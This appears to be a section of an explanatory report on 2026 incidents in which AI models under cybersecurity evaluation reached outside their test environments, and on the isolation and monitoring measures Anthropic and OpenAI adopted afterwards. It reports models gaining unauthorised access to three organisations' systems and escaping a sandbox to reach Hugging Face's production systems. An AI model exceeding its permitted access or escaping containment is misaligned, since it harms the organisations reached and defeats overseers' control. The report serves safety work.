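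### Test environments with a way out

In 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI found that isolation had also failed in their own tests. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that Claude models gained unauthorised access to the systems of three organisations because a partner's supposedly sealed test environment was connected to the internet by mistake. Anthropic had told Claude in the prompt that it had no internet access, but nothing in the environment enforced this. OpenAI's models escaped an isolated environment through a previously unknown flaw and reached the production systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data.

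Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) acknowledges that the company had relied largely on one layer of defence, the configuration of the test environment. Its new rules for cybersecurity tests call for blocking internet access by default, checking the configuration before every evaluation, and monitoring live with the ability to end a run. Prompts should also phrase limits as instructions, such as "do not access the internet", rather than claim that access is impossible.

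OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes network controls designed so that one compromised program can't open a path to the internet by itself. OpenAI also removed shared services that might be vulnerable. These changes delayed its research, and its expanded monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing cost of running the monitored models.

OpenAI's incident is a warning against relying too heavily on any sandbox, since even a correctly configured one may contain an undiscovered flaw. Anthropic has moved its high-risk internal cybersecurity tests to stronger isolation, and it now has unreleased models try to break out so it can fix the weaknesses they find.
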